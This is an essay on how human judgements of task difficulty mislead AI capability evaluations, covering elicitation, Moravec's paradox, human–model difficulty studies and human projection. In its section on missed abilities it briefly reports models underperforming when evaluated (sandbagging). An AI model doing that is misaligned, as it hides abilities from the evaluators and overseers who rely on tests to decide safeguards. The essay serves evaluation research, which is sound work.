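# How human intuitions about task difficulty distort assessments of AI capability

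## Where judgements of difficulty enter an AI capability evaluation

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, as opposed to what it tends to do. Its designers have to decide which tasks are hard, and because they lack a better guide, they mostly go by how hard the tasks are for people. The order of difficulty is often different for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec described this mismatch in the 1980s, and the claim that what people find hard is easy for machines, and the reverse, is now called Moravec's paradox. A tester who relies on human experience can therefore overlook an ability that a system has, or credit it with one that it lacks.

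Most current tests are of large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and produce text or computer code. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as hacking or help with biological weapons. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine such abilities, including deception, cyber-offence and building further AI systems. It separates whether a model has an ability from whether it is inclined to use it, which requires a different kind of test.

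*Declare and Justify* (2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators consider how a future system could do harm and work out which lesser abilities would appear before the dangerous ones. They then design proxy tasks to stand in for those lesser abilities and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer stops development or deployment until adequate precautions are in place. This procedure assumes that the lesser ability appears first, and early enough for somebody to notice. Evaluators must judge which abilities count as lesser, and the obvious guide is the order in which people learn things.

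Developers test their own models, and Shevlane and colleagues saw no substitute for this because a company's staff know the design and have the deepest access. Governments have also set up institutes to test models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It also coordinates a network of ten members, described in its *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Independent evaluators test models too. For example, METR, then called ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release.

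Companies and governments rely partly on these tests when making decisions about a model's release, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Test results can also influence whether developers continue a training run and how closely they guard the finished model against theft. In the European Union, a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 describes how developers can meet their legal duties, including testing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the Code may shape expectations elsewhere.

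### Human difficulty and model difficulty

People judge difficulty in several ways that need not agree. Almost every licensed driver can drive to the supermarket, and an experienced one can chat for the whole ten-minute trip. Yet learning to drive took many hours of lessons, and an adult who had never had one could probably not drive out of the car park. Finding the last missing word in the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, a puzzle in which players form words from seven letters, takes no training beyond ordinary literacy, but many players never find it, and the search feels like work. Driving is much the harder task if difficulty is judged by the training needed, but the puzzle is harder if it is judged by felt effort or by the share of practised people who fail.

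Human difficulty means how hard a task is for a stated group of people, measured by the share who fail, the time they take or the training they need. This definition excludes felt effort because other people can't check it, though a tester probably still considers it first when guessing how hard a task is.

Model difficulty is the share of attempts at a task that a stated model fails under a stated test set-up. The definition includes the set-up because the same model can fail a task under one set-up and pass it under another. One part of the set-up is the budget of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports tests from 2026 in which testers raised this budget step by step. Models solved about 8% of the institute's narrow cybersecurity tasks only with 10 million tokens or more, and some of these tasks needed up to 50 million. An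 evaluator who stopped at one million would have recorded only failures on them. Larger budgets did not help on HealthBench, a medical test, where every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

Whether what is hard for people is also hard for models has to be checked task by task. For the Spelling Bee, *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the results of 10,000 human solvers per puzzle with the rate at which models missed words. The rank correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.42, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. Models tended to miss the words that people missed, but the relation was too weak to predict one from the other with confidence. The link was weaker still in the marking of short written answers. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) found that agreement between human markers did not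 reliably predict how well a language model would agree with them, and warned practitioners against "anthropomorphizing item difficulty".

### Elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. It often involves an agent set-up, in which the model runs in a loop with tools, files and feedback so that it can act, check the result and try again. The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a model shows in a test and what it shows with better elicitation.

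METR (2024) tried to measure that gap with 195 computing and reasoning tasks. The base version of GPT-4, which had not been trained to follow instructions, completed 5% of them in a simple agent set-up. The version OpenAI released in June 2023, which had that training, completed 30% in the same set-up. METR then added better tools and had a second model pick the most promising of eight possible actions at each step. This raised the figure to 38%, though the last increase was not statistically significant. Two publicly available agent programs did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model, so a careless set-up can also hide ability that a plain one would have shown. AISI found that newer models gain more from a larger token budget than older ones do, so the effect is not limited to models as old as GPT-4.

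*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that a developer's test result is a lower bound on what its model can do, because somebody else may elicit more. Many months passed before researchers showed that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, gave considerably better answers when asked for intermediate steps of reasoning. Shevlane and colleagues use the term "capability overhang" for an ability that a model has but the research community has not noticed.

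### Four points of entry

Evaluators rely on their sense of difficulty when they choose tasks. They learn little if the model passes everything or fails everything, so somebody has to guess beforehand which range of difficulty will produce mixed results. METR said its staff "guessed" that the difficulty was appropriate in its GPT-4 experiment, and they kept some groups of tasks only after a trial run had produced at least one success. In public benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, the difficulty labels often record human opinion. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) gives as examples the mathematics set MATH, the science set GPQA, where experts rated the questions, and the linguistics set LingOly. METR (2024), in an example protocol for testing autonomous systems, sorted tasks by the time a person would need, from a few minutes to more than a hundred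 hours, and conceded that this is "not a great metric" of difficulty for models. Omitted tasks are a bigger worry than mislabelled ones. Evaluators leave out tasks that seem trivial because they assume every model will pass them, and tasks that seem hopeless because running them looks like a waste of money.

Money also limits elicitation. AISI notes that a token budget that is too low underestimates the model, while one that is too high spends money on tokens that add nothing. The international network has left open which elicitation measures evaluators should prioritise. Evaluators can fill this gap by basing the budget on how difficult a task is for humans. METR's protocol, for example, gives each task a computing budget worth at least twice what human labour on it would cost. AISI's findings offer some support for such a rule, since the tokens an agent needs rise with the time a skilled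 person needs, at least in cybersecurity and software engineering. But tasks vary widely around that trend, and the budget will be too small for a task that is quick for a person but laborious for a model.

Expectations about what a model can do can also end testing early. One developer, whose safety framework is reviewed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), promises in-depth tests with serious elicitation only if preliminary tests cannot rule out a hazardous ability. But preliminary tests are the most likely to underestimate a model. The European code is stricter. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use elicitation that is at least state of the art and matches what potential misusers could manage. Evaluators still have to judge when the match is good enough.

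Once results are in, the evaluator has to decide what to infer from success or failure on one task about performance on others. With people, such inferences are fairly safe, since somebody who can prove a hard theorem can also count. Quality checks for AI tests rely on the same expectation. In its guidelines on elicitation, METR (2024) expects success to fall from nearly always on the easiest tasks to nearly never on the hardest. Many failures on easy tasks may indicate poor elicitation, and occasional successes on very hard ones may be lucky guesses. These warnings are sensible, and METR acknowledges that an estimate of difficulty may itself be wrong. But a model whose abilities are ordered differently from a person's would produce the same warning signs as a faulty test.

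Readers generalise too, and researchers often encourage them to. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts in a set of 18,574 papers testing language models state their conclusions about "AI" as a category. It gives the hypothetical example of a clinical study that tests a small, cheap model without tools or reasoning mode, which a newspaper then reports as "AI fails at clinical diagnosis".

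Judgements of difficulty enter at one last point, which is specific to evaluating threats. A cyberattack or a biological attack takes many steps, and evaluators concentrate on the bottleneck, the step that stops most attackers. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Google DeepMind looked for bottlenecks in cyberattacks. The team selected seven typical forms of attack by drawing on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. It then combined records of past breaches with experts' estimates of how much time, effort and knowledge each phase takes, which it calls subjective. The approach is reasonable, since AI can help an attacker most where a phase demands the most. But it identifies the bottleneck for human attackers, and an AI agent may get through that step and then fail at one that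 no expert thought worth listing. The team's results suggest that existing tests focused too heavily on exploiting vulnerabilities, while models showed promise in less studied phases such as reconnaissance and avoiding detection.

A bottleneck also protects only if there is no way round it. Suppose an evaluator multiplies the chances of success at each step of an attack, and one step has a chance of only 0.1. The estimate for the whole attack can then be no higher than 0.1. But if there is a second, independent route past that step with a 0.5 chance of success, the chance that at least one route works is 1 − (0.9 × 0.5), or 0.55. These numbers are invented, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) says of two links in its model of biological risk that simple multiplication understates the danger where one route can replace another.

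### Abilities missed and abilities overrated

If an evaluation misses an ability, the developer may release the model without the safeguards it needs or guard it poorly against theft. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the mistake is close to irreversible, because anyone can keep a copy and continue trying to elicit the ability. A reassuring score can be worse than no score; Shevlane and colleagues warned of risky models being deployed under a false sense of security. Evaluations can also miss abilities for reasons other than misjudged difficulty. In some experiments, models have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, a pattern known as sandbagging.

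Testers overrate a model when they treat a success as stronger evidence of capability than it is. The model may have met the answers in training or found a shortcut through a multiple-choice format. Testers may also assume that a model that passes an exam only an expert could pass has the expert's more basic skills. Overrating leads to restrictions that burden legitimate users, delayed releases, and defensive work that would have done more good elsewhere. METR's protocol treats this as the less serious mistake. It recommends very cautious thresholds because a developer who crosses one can pause and run better tests before paying for expensive protection. But a company in a race may lose customers to less careful competitors during even a pause. Policymakers face a similar problem, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence dilemma. Acting early may produce useless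 or harmful rules, while waiting may leave society exposed.

A genuine success shows that the model can do the task under the set-up tested, but a failure shows only that this set-up did not bring out the ability. For this reason, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* recommends that developers publish their results as lower bounds on capability, together with the test conditions.

When a result contradicts what testers expected, four questions help to establish why:

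1. What did people expect, and did they commit themselves before the test?
2. What did the test measure, with which model and which set-up?
3. What turned out to be so?
4. How much of the gap between expectation and result came from a human sense of difficulty, and how much from a newer model, a poor set-up or chance?

Rerunning the old model in a better set-up separates the effect of the set-up from that of a newer model. Tests also need to be repeated many times to account for chance. METR found that success could vary a great deal between runs, even with the same agent and instructions. Few published tests include all of these comparisons, so evaluators usually have to estimate the share due to human misjudgement from what the other explanations don't account for.

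## Moravec's paradox and the measured relation between human and machine difficulty

Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. The claim grew out of early robotics. By 1965, as Moravec recounted in *The Universal Robot* (1991), programs could prove theorems in logic and geometry and solve calculus problems. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs did about as well as first-year college students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely.

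Moravec also tried to quantify the difference. He compared the circuits of the human retina with computer programs that detect edges and motion, and estimated that a computer would need a billion calculations per second to match one retina. By his reckoning, an average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable in perception, movement and common sense.

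Moravec explained the paradox by evolution. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have become very efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it. They overlook their skill at seeing because everybody has it, and they admire reasoning because it takes effort.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, focused instead on what people can observe of their own thinking. In *The Society of Mind* (1986) he wrote that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". For example, people can write down the rules of chess but not how they recognise a face. The psychologist Steven Pinker summarised the idea in *The Language Instinct* (1994), writing that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard".

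These versions make different predictions. Pinker's slogan sets no limits on where it applies. Moravec's argument concerns the amount of computation a skill requires, so it should hold however engineers build the machine. Minsky's explanation applies mainly to programs that people write by hand, and it is much weaker for machines that can learn a skill from examples.

*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) defends a revised form of the evolutionary argument. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, far too few to specify each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. Evolution must therefore have improved the brain's general design and its way of learning, and the improvement would have been greatest for skills that were both old and valuable for survival and reproduction. Age alone does not make a skill hard for machines to match. Communication is an old skill,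 yet computers exchange data far faster than people can talk.

Erdil also suggested that the pattern surprises people because they judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers outdo the typical one. Walking looks easy because almost everyone does it about equally well, while mathematics looks hard because one mathematician may be ten times as productive as another. If this is right, people's sense of a task's difficulty mostly reflects how much they differ in ability, and is a poor guide to how much computation the task takes.

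### How selection could produce the paradox

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) argued that nobody had ever tested the claim. A test would rate a sample of tasks by how hard each is for people and for AI, then plot the two ratings against each other. Choosing the sample is a problem because AI researchers who say the paradox holds are thinking of tasks that interest them, which are either easy for people and hard for AI or the reverse. This leaves out tasks that are easy for both or hard for both.

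Playing football is easy for people and hard for AI, which makes it an attractive research goal, and some researchers build puzzles that fit the same description. Searching the web is hard for people and easy for computers, so companies invest heavily in it. Programmers also solve thousands of tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image or playing tic-tac-toe, but these get little attention. Narayanan's examples of tasks that are hard for both are predicting hit songs or share prices, reading undeciphered ancient scripts and building a Dyson sphere, a structure that would surround a star to collect its energy. People rarely discuss these either, because there is little progress to report.

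To see how strong the effect can be, suppose there are 1,000 tasks, most of which are either hard for both people and machines or easy for both. Researchers then forget 95% of the tasks in those two groups.

| Group of tasks | All tasks | Tasks that researchers remember |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for both | 400 | 20 |
| Hard for both | 400 | 20 |
| Easy for people, hard for machines | 100 | 100 |
| Hard for people, easy for machines | 100 | 100 |
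| Correlation | +0.6 | −0.67 |

For a table of this kind, the correlation is (*ad* − *bc*) divided by the square root of the product of the row and column totals. The counts *a* and *d* are for the two matching groups, where tasks are similarly difficult for people and machines, and *b* and *c* are for the two mixed groups. For all 1,000 tasks, the correlation is (400 × 400 − 100 × 100) / (500 × 500), or +0.6. For the remembered tasks, it is (20 × 20 − 100 × 100) / (120 × 120), or about −0.67. The correlation falls to zero once researchers have forgotten 75% of the matching tasks.

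In this invented world, 100 of the 500 tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, or 20%. Among the 120 hard tasks that researchers remember, the share is 83%. Someone who based a forecast on the remembered tasks would therefore expect machines to master most of what people find hard, rather than one task in five.

The calculation shows only that selection could create the paradox. Nobody knows the real counts, and it is unclear how to count tasks, since adding two single digits could count as one task or as a hundred. A correlation between human and machine difficulty means little until someone states which tasks it covers.

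Narayanan also rejected the evolutionary explanation. Moravec had in mind reasoning systems such as STRIPS, a program from the 1970s that planned how to stack blocks. Such systems work in closed domains like chess, where the rules are fully specified, but fail in the real world, where reasoning needs common sense. Common sense is supposed to be hard for machines, so reasoning in general can't be easy for them. Narayanan speculated that human reasoning builds on abilities that animals developed long ago, and that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning to automate. He and Moravec disagree less than it seems, since Moravec himself complained that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. When Moravec called computers the equals of people, he meant only in very narrow areas of rational thought.

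Narayanan worried most about people using the paradox to guide their actions. The belief that reasoning is easy for machines leads people to expect superhuman AI soon in science or government, while the belief that physical skill is hard for machines makes them feel safe from sudden progress in robotics. Computer vision was also a standard example of a hard problem until deep learning, which trains many-layered networks on large amounts of data, transformed object recognition around 2012. Most of the ideas behind deep learning predated Moravec's book, but researchers had not yet run them on graphics processors.

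### Correlations within and between kinds of task

Several studies have compared human and machine difficulty on specific sets of tasks, though none has sampled all tasks. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open-science project BLOOM. The models added numbers of up to 100 digits, solved anagrams, named the largest city within a given distance of another, answered science questions and rearranged information such as timetables. The researchers asked each question in 15 wordings.

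The study rated difficulty by features such as the number of carries in a sum or letters in an anagram. It then asked people, mostly non-experts, how likely a person would be to fail, and used their answers to convert each feature to a scale from 0 to 100. The sum 24,427 + 7,120 scored about 35, and the anagram "efe" about 18. Because the scale measures how likely people think human failure is, the study is a fairly direct test of the intuition evaluators use.

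Human intuition ranked the questions quite well, in that the models' accuracy fell as expected human difficulty rose. The correlations were high everywhere except for BLOOM on addition. Zhou and colleagues call this agreement difficulty concordance. But the models made mistakes even on the easiest questions, except for GPT-4, which was almost perfect on the easier science questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the lowest level of difficulty, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty.

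A model can show high concordance with human judgments of difficulty and still be unreliable on easy questions. If it answers 80% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones correctly, it fits human expectations of which questions are harder but still fails one easy question in five. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a user who sees a model add 50-digit numbers and trusts it as a calculator, only to find that it gets 3,913 + 92 wrong. The user has assumed that what predicts human performance also predicts AI performance, which is known as human projection. Users could not rely on refusals as a warning, because the newer models rarely declined to answer and did not do so noticeably more often on harder questions.

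These models are now old, and they worked without tools or extended reasoning. The Universitat Politècnica de València's press release *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* reported the same mismatch in two later systems, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but those also date from 2024. Moros-Daval, a member of the team, has since worked on models that reply "I don't know" when their confidence is below a set threshold (*How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?*, 2025). The aim is a range of easy questions for which users get either a correct answer or "I don't know".

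*Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (Wang, Insulla and Montanari, 2026) tests more recent models. In the main experiment, 104 American adults and three models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) worked on 100 small puzzles, 20 of each of five types: reaching 24 with four numbers, finding the shortest path through a maze, placing rooks on a board so that none attacks another, Minesweeper and Sudoku. People solved 90.5% of the puzzles and the models solved nearly all of them, so there were too few failures to compare the puzzles' difficulty that way. The researchers instead measured effort by the median time people took and the median number of tokens the models used for reasoning.

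Within each type of puzzle, those that were harder for people tended to be harder for models too. The average correlation with people was 0.59 for GPT, 0.62 for Gemini and 0.72 for Claude, about as high as the correlations between one model and another (0.60 to 0.72). The correlation varied by puzzle type. For GPT, it was 0.85 on the rooks puzzles but only 0.17 on Sudoku, though the figures for individual types are imprecise because each had only 20 puzzles.

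When Wang and colleagues pooled all 100 puzzles, the relation reversed. Correlations between people and models ranged from −0.51 to −0.32, while those between models rose to 0.76–0.88. On average, arithmetic puzzles took people the most effort and every model the least. Mazes took the models the most effort but were easier than average for people.

Human and model difficulty can be positively correlated within each type of task but negatively correlated across types. Suppose that three arithmetic puzzles take people 40, 50 and 60 seconds and a model 100, 200 and 300 tokens, while three mazes take people 10, 20 and 30 seconds and the model 1,000, 1,100 and 1,200 tokens. The correlation is a perfect 1 within each type, but about −0.78 across all six puzzles. Someone who looked only at the mazes would conclude that human difficulty predicts model difficulty very well, and would miss the Moravec's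 paradox that appears when mazes are compared with arithmetic, since the mazes take people less time but the model more tokens.

Other studies compared different kinds of task and found that those harder for people tended to be harder for models too. *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compared people with nine language models on 19 combinations of task and language, such as judging the sentiment of Arabic text or ranking documents by their relevance to a query. The rank correlation between human and model scores was 0.52. However, the human scores came from only three of the researchers, usually one or two to a task, with 20 to 50 examples per task. Some tasks also had doubtful answer keys. On one that asked for the emotion in a short text, people scored only 45.8% and often disagreed with each other. A bad answer key lowers scores for both people and models, so a task can seem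 hard for both when the fault is in the test.

*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger human sample of 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. It compared them with 22 models that process both images and text, on six tasks that included vocabulary, mathematics and mental rotation (recognising a rotated shape). Across the six tasks, difficulty for children correlated positively with difficulty for models, more strongly for larger and better models. Within a task, the correlations were mostly positive but small, the opposite of the pattern in the puzzle study.

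| Study | Measure of difficulty | Within one kind of task | Between kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | People: expected failures. Models: actual failures | High, with one exception | Not reported |
| Wang and colleagues | People: time. Models: reasoning tokens | 0.59 to 0.72 | −0.51 to −0.32, all puzzles pooled |
| El Assadi and colleagues | Scores | Not reported | 0.52 |
| Tan and colleagues | People: estimated from children's answers. Models: accuracy | Small, mostly positive | Positive |

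Much of the disagreement probably comes from how broadly each study defines a task. All the mazes in the puzzle study follow the same rules, and a longer or more tangled maze means more work for any solver. The mathematics task for children mixes several skills, so a correlation within it compares different kinds of problem. Tan and colleagues found that children were relatively better at addition and models at fractions, and that the models had most trouble counting objects in a picture. Very low and very high scores also limited some of the correlations. All the models were close to guessing on mental rotation, so differences between items were mostly noise, and two models got all the retained mathematics items right.

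The correlation between human and machine difficulty across kinds of task depends on which kinds the researchers include. The puzzle study has five and the children's study six, so replacing one or two could change the size of the correlation or even its sign. A set with many sums and mazes will favour the paradox, while one with easy vocabulary and hard spatial puzzles will count against it. Format also matters, because the models received the puzzles as images and some of their effort on mazes may have gone into working out where the walls were.

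Human difficulty is thus most useful to evaluators for ordering variants of a single task, such as longer and shorter mazes, though the Spelling Bee results showed that it can be a weak guide even there. It is much less useful for deciding which kinds of task to leave out of a test. Results from an earlier model would be a better basis for that decision, because the three models in the puzzle study agreed closely with each other.

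### Predictions and the results of 2026

In a critique published in January 2026, Narayanan included undeciphered scripts among his examples of tasks that are hard for both people and machines. That autumn, people using AI models solved dozens of historical ciphers. But a cipher usually hides a language that somebody can already read, so these solutions are little evidence that AI can decipher scripts whose language may be unknown.

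Narayanan also gave the example of NP-complete problems, saying there are strong mathematical reasons to think they will always be hard for AI. A solution to such a problem can be checked quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. A fast method for any one of these problems would yield fast methods for all of them. The standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false for *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions with three terms each. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the worst cases of 3-SAT take at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some constant *c* greater than zero, so this minimum doubles each time *n* grows by a fixed amount.

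In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). An internal Claude model had already found the core of a separate refutation without human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). In the new algorithms, the exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables, *n*, but the amount of work can still be enormous. If the exponent were the square root of *n*, 10,000 variables would take about 2^100 steps, far more than any computer could perform. P versus NP, the question of whether every NP-complete problem has a truly fast method, remains open.

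The refutation leaves NP-complete problems in the hard group, but it shows that "hard for AI" covers two different things: running an algorithm on a huge input and discovering a better algorithm. The mathematical argument for lasting hardness applies only to the first, and only to the worst cases as inputs grow. For example, Sudoku generalized to boards of any size is NP-complete, but a phone can quickly solve a newspaper Sudoku.

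Everyone who has tried to solve an open problem in mathematics has failed, so all open problems have the highest possible human difficulty if the measure is the share of people who fail. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months before December 2026. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous of these problems, on 20 November.

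djbinder found that counterexamples, single cases that disprove a general statement, made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This does not support the objection sceptics could raise that AI had merely searched for counterexamples, which they could argue takes less insight than a proof. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found almost the same share of counterexamples in a large OpenAI release on 6 October, at 78 of 372 results, or 21%.

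The same release is useful because the number of attempts is known. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model and obtained results on 372 of them, or roughly 9%. About a quarter of those results covered only special cases. The other 91% of the problems remained in the group that is hard for both humans and the model, which Narayanan expected people to ignore. Headlines about solved problems give the opposite impression. Human difficulty could not have predicted which 372 problems the model would get results on, because on this measure it was the same for all 4,000.

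Experts had expected less. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' first responses to the release, Tim Santens called one result something "I thought was complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned to find one of his own favourite techniques in the solutions to two very different problems. This hints at one reason for the misjudgement. A problem may defeat people because the useful idea comes from a distant field, and a model trained on text from many fields is less likely to miss it. But these mathematicians recorded their expectations only after the release, and newer models account for much of the surprise. In mid-2025, AI's most prominent achievement in mathematics was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students.

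Erdil's forecast is better evidence because Erdil committed to it in advance, in December 2024. It predicted that AI would automate software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and science early, before jobs such as plumbing, car repair and surgery. The mathematical part has held up very well. This supports the evolutionary argument, but not decisively, because Erdil also relied on the availability of training data, and people have written down a great deal of mathematics and software.

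Manual skill is the other half of the paradox, and people have both overestimated and underestimated robots' progress in it. Moravec himself expected general-purpose robots to be cleaning bathrooms and cooking gourmet meals between 2000 and 2010. More recently, the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a "Robot Olympics" of household tasks that looked simple but robotics experts considered exceptionally hard, with bronze, silver and gold levels in five events. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that the robotics company trained its existing model further on these tasks, using under nine hours of new data for most of them. The robots reached gold in three events, by going through a self-closing door, using a key and washing a greasy pan. They reached silver in the other two, where the company judged the gold tasks physically impossible for the robot's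 gripper.

The robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average, far below what most adults would manage. The result still counts against the idea that physical skill must come slowly, because the company did not treat the work as a focused research project. A comparison model without earlier training on robot data failed every task. Physical Intelligence therefore attributes the paradox to a shortage of data: the web is full of text about mathematics, but nobody posts instructions for moving an arm to clean a pan, because people all know how to do it without being able to put it into words. This repeats Minsky's point about awareness, except that a company can fill the gap by recording demonstrations. Even specialists' rankings of difficulty for robots were unreliable. Holson ranked using a key (gold) as harder than making a peanut butter sandwich (silver), but the company thought the sandwich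 was harder.

Narayanan expected AI reasoning to remain weak in open-ended work, and the mathematical results do not refute him. A proof is either valid or not, and 42% of the results in OpenAI's October release came with a complete proof that a computer can check. A model can practise on such problems and get accurate feedback each time. It cannot write millions of legal arguments and learn at once which ones are good, and in medicine it is limited by existing medical knowledge. On this account, a task's difficulty for AI depends on whether the answer can be checked quickly, which has little to do with how hard the task feels to a person. Without such a check, open-ended work is also expensive to test, so evaluators are likely to have the least evidence about AI in the areas where their intuitions are hardest to correct.

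## How people infer an AI system's abilities from one success or failure

Nobody can test a model on every task it might face, so people watch it succeed or fail at a few tasks and infer how it would do on others. When they judge a person this way, they allow for the difficulty of the task. A job applicant who cannot add two small numbers probably cannot keep accounts, but one who fails to prove a hard theorem may still be an excellent accountant. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) studied what happens when people reason about machines in the same way, a habit they call human projection.

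Their model starts from how people judge one another. An observer credits each person with a single level of ability and each task with a single level of difficulty. Success on a hard task is then stronger evidence of high ability than success on an easy one, and failure on an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failure on a hard one. School examiners make much the same assumptions when they estimate pupils' ability from test scores. Projection comes in when the observer has to guess how difficult a task is for a machine:

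perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × actual AI difficulty

The number λ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, the observer knows which tasks are hard for the machine, and at 1 the observer relies only on how hard tasks are for humans. Even at 0, the observer assumes that one scale of ability covers all the tasks. Whether AI systems can be ranked on such a scale is an open question.

### What one failure should change

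Suppose an observer thinks a system is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong system fails a certain easy task 2% of the time and a weak one fails it 40% of the time. If the system fails the task once, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that it is strong from 50% to (0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.40), or about 5%.

Now suppose that strong and weak systems both fail this task 20% of the time and differ only on other tasks. The same calculation gives (0.5 × 0.20) / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.20), which is 50%, so the observer has learned nothing about the system's strength. The failure is still a reason not to use the system for that task.

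An observer who can't tell which set of failure rates is right should settle on an estimate between the two they imply. If the observer weights both sets equally, a strong system fails 11% of the time and a weak one 30%, so a single failure lowers the probability that the system is strong to about 27%. Two people who disagree about what a silly mistake proves may therefore disagree only about these failure rates, which further tests can measure.

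The same reasoning applies to successes. Suppose the easy task has the failure rates from the first example, and that strong systems solve a hard task 60% of the time and weak systems 5%.

| Observed result | Chance if strong | Chance if weak | Probability of "strong" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the easy task | 2% | 40% | 5% |
| Solves the easy task | 98% | 60% | 62% |
| Fails the hard task | 40% | 95% | 30% |
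| Solves the hard task | 60% | 5% | 92% |

This observer's estimate of a machine's ability changes most when the machine fails an easy task or succeeds at a hard one. A machine whose order of difficulty differs from the human one will often do both, so the percentages in the table are wrong for it.

### Predicting answers to school mathematics

To test whether people project, Dreyfuss and Raux needed an AI system whose success did not depend on how hard people found a problem. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international study of pupils' mathematics and science, and paid adults to solve them. They measured each problem's human difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong, which ranged from 0 to 92%. They then gave each problem once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. It answered 82% correctly and failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human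 difficulty.

That model is long superseded, and a current one would probably solve nearly all of these problems. Its age matters less here than in most studies, because the experiment measured people's expectations and required only a machine whose pattern of mistakes was unlike a person's.

In the main experiment, 911 participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had answered each of ten problems correctly, and 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person. Neither group knew of the other. Participants also solved the problems themselves and earned more for accurate estimates. The average estimate was 80% for ChatGPT and 64% for the person, but both groups expected worse performance on harder problems. For every 10-point increase in human difficulty, estimates fell by 6.6 points for the person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Participants gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest problems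 and 65% on the hardest, but its actual success rate was close to 80% on both.

The gentler slope for ChatGPT could mean that people only partly project human difficulty onto it, or that they think machines are good at mathematics. For a fairer comparison, Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the most optimistic tenth of the participants who were predicting a person's performance. These participants' estimates fell by 3.5 points for every 10-point increase in difficulty, almost the same as for ChatGPT, which favours the second explanation.

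Participants next made an estimate for one more problem, which was hard. They saw how ChatGPT or the person had done on a different problem, and could then revise the estimate. As the theory predicts, a success raised estimates more if that problem was hard, and a failure lowered them more if it was easy. Difficulty mattered more after a success than after a failure. The fitted slopes imply that ChatGPT's success on a hard problem raised estimates by about 13 points more than success on an easy one, while failure on an easy problem lowered them by about 5 points more than failure on a hard one. For the person, the differences were about 16 and 11 points.

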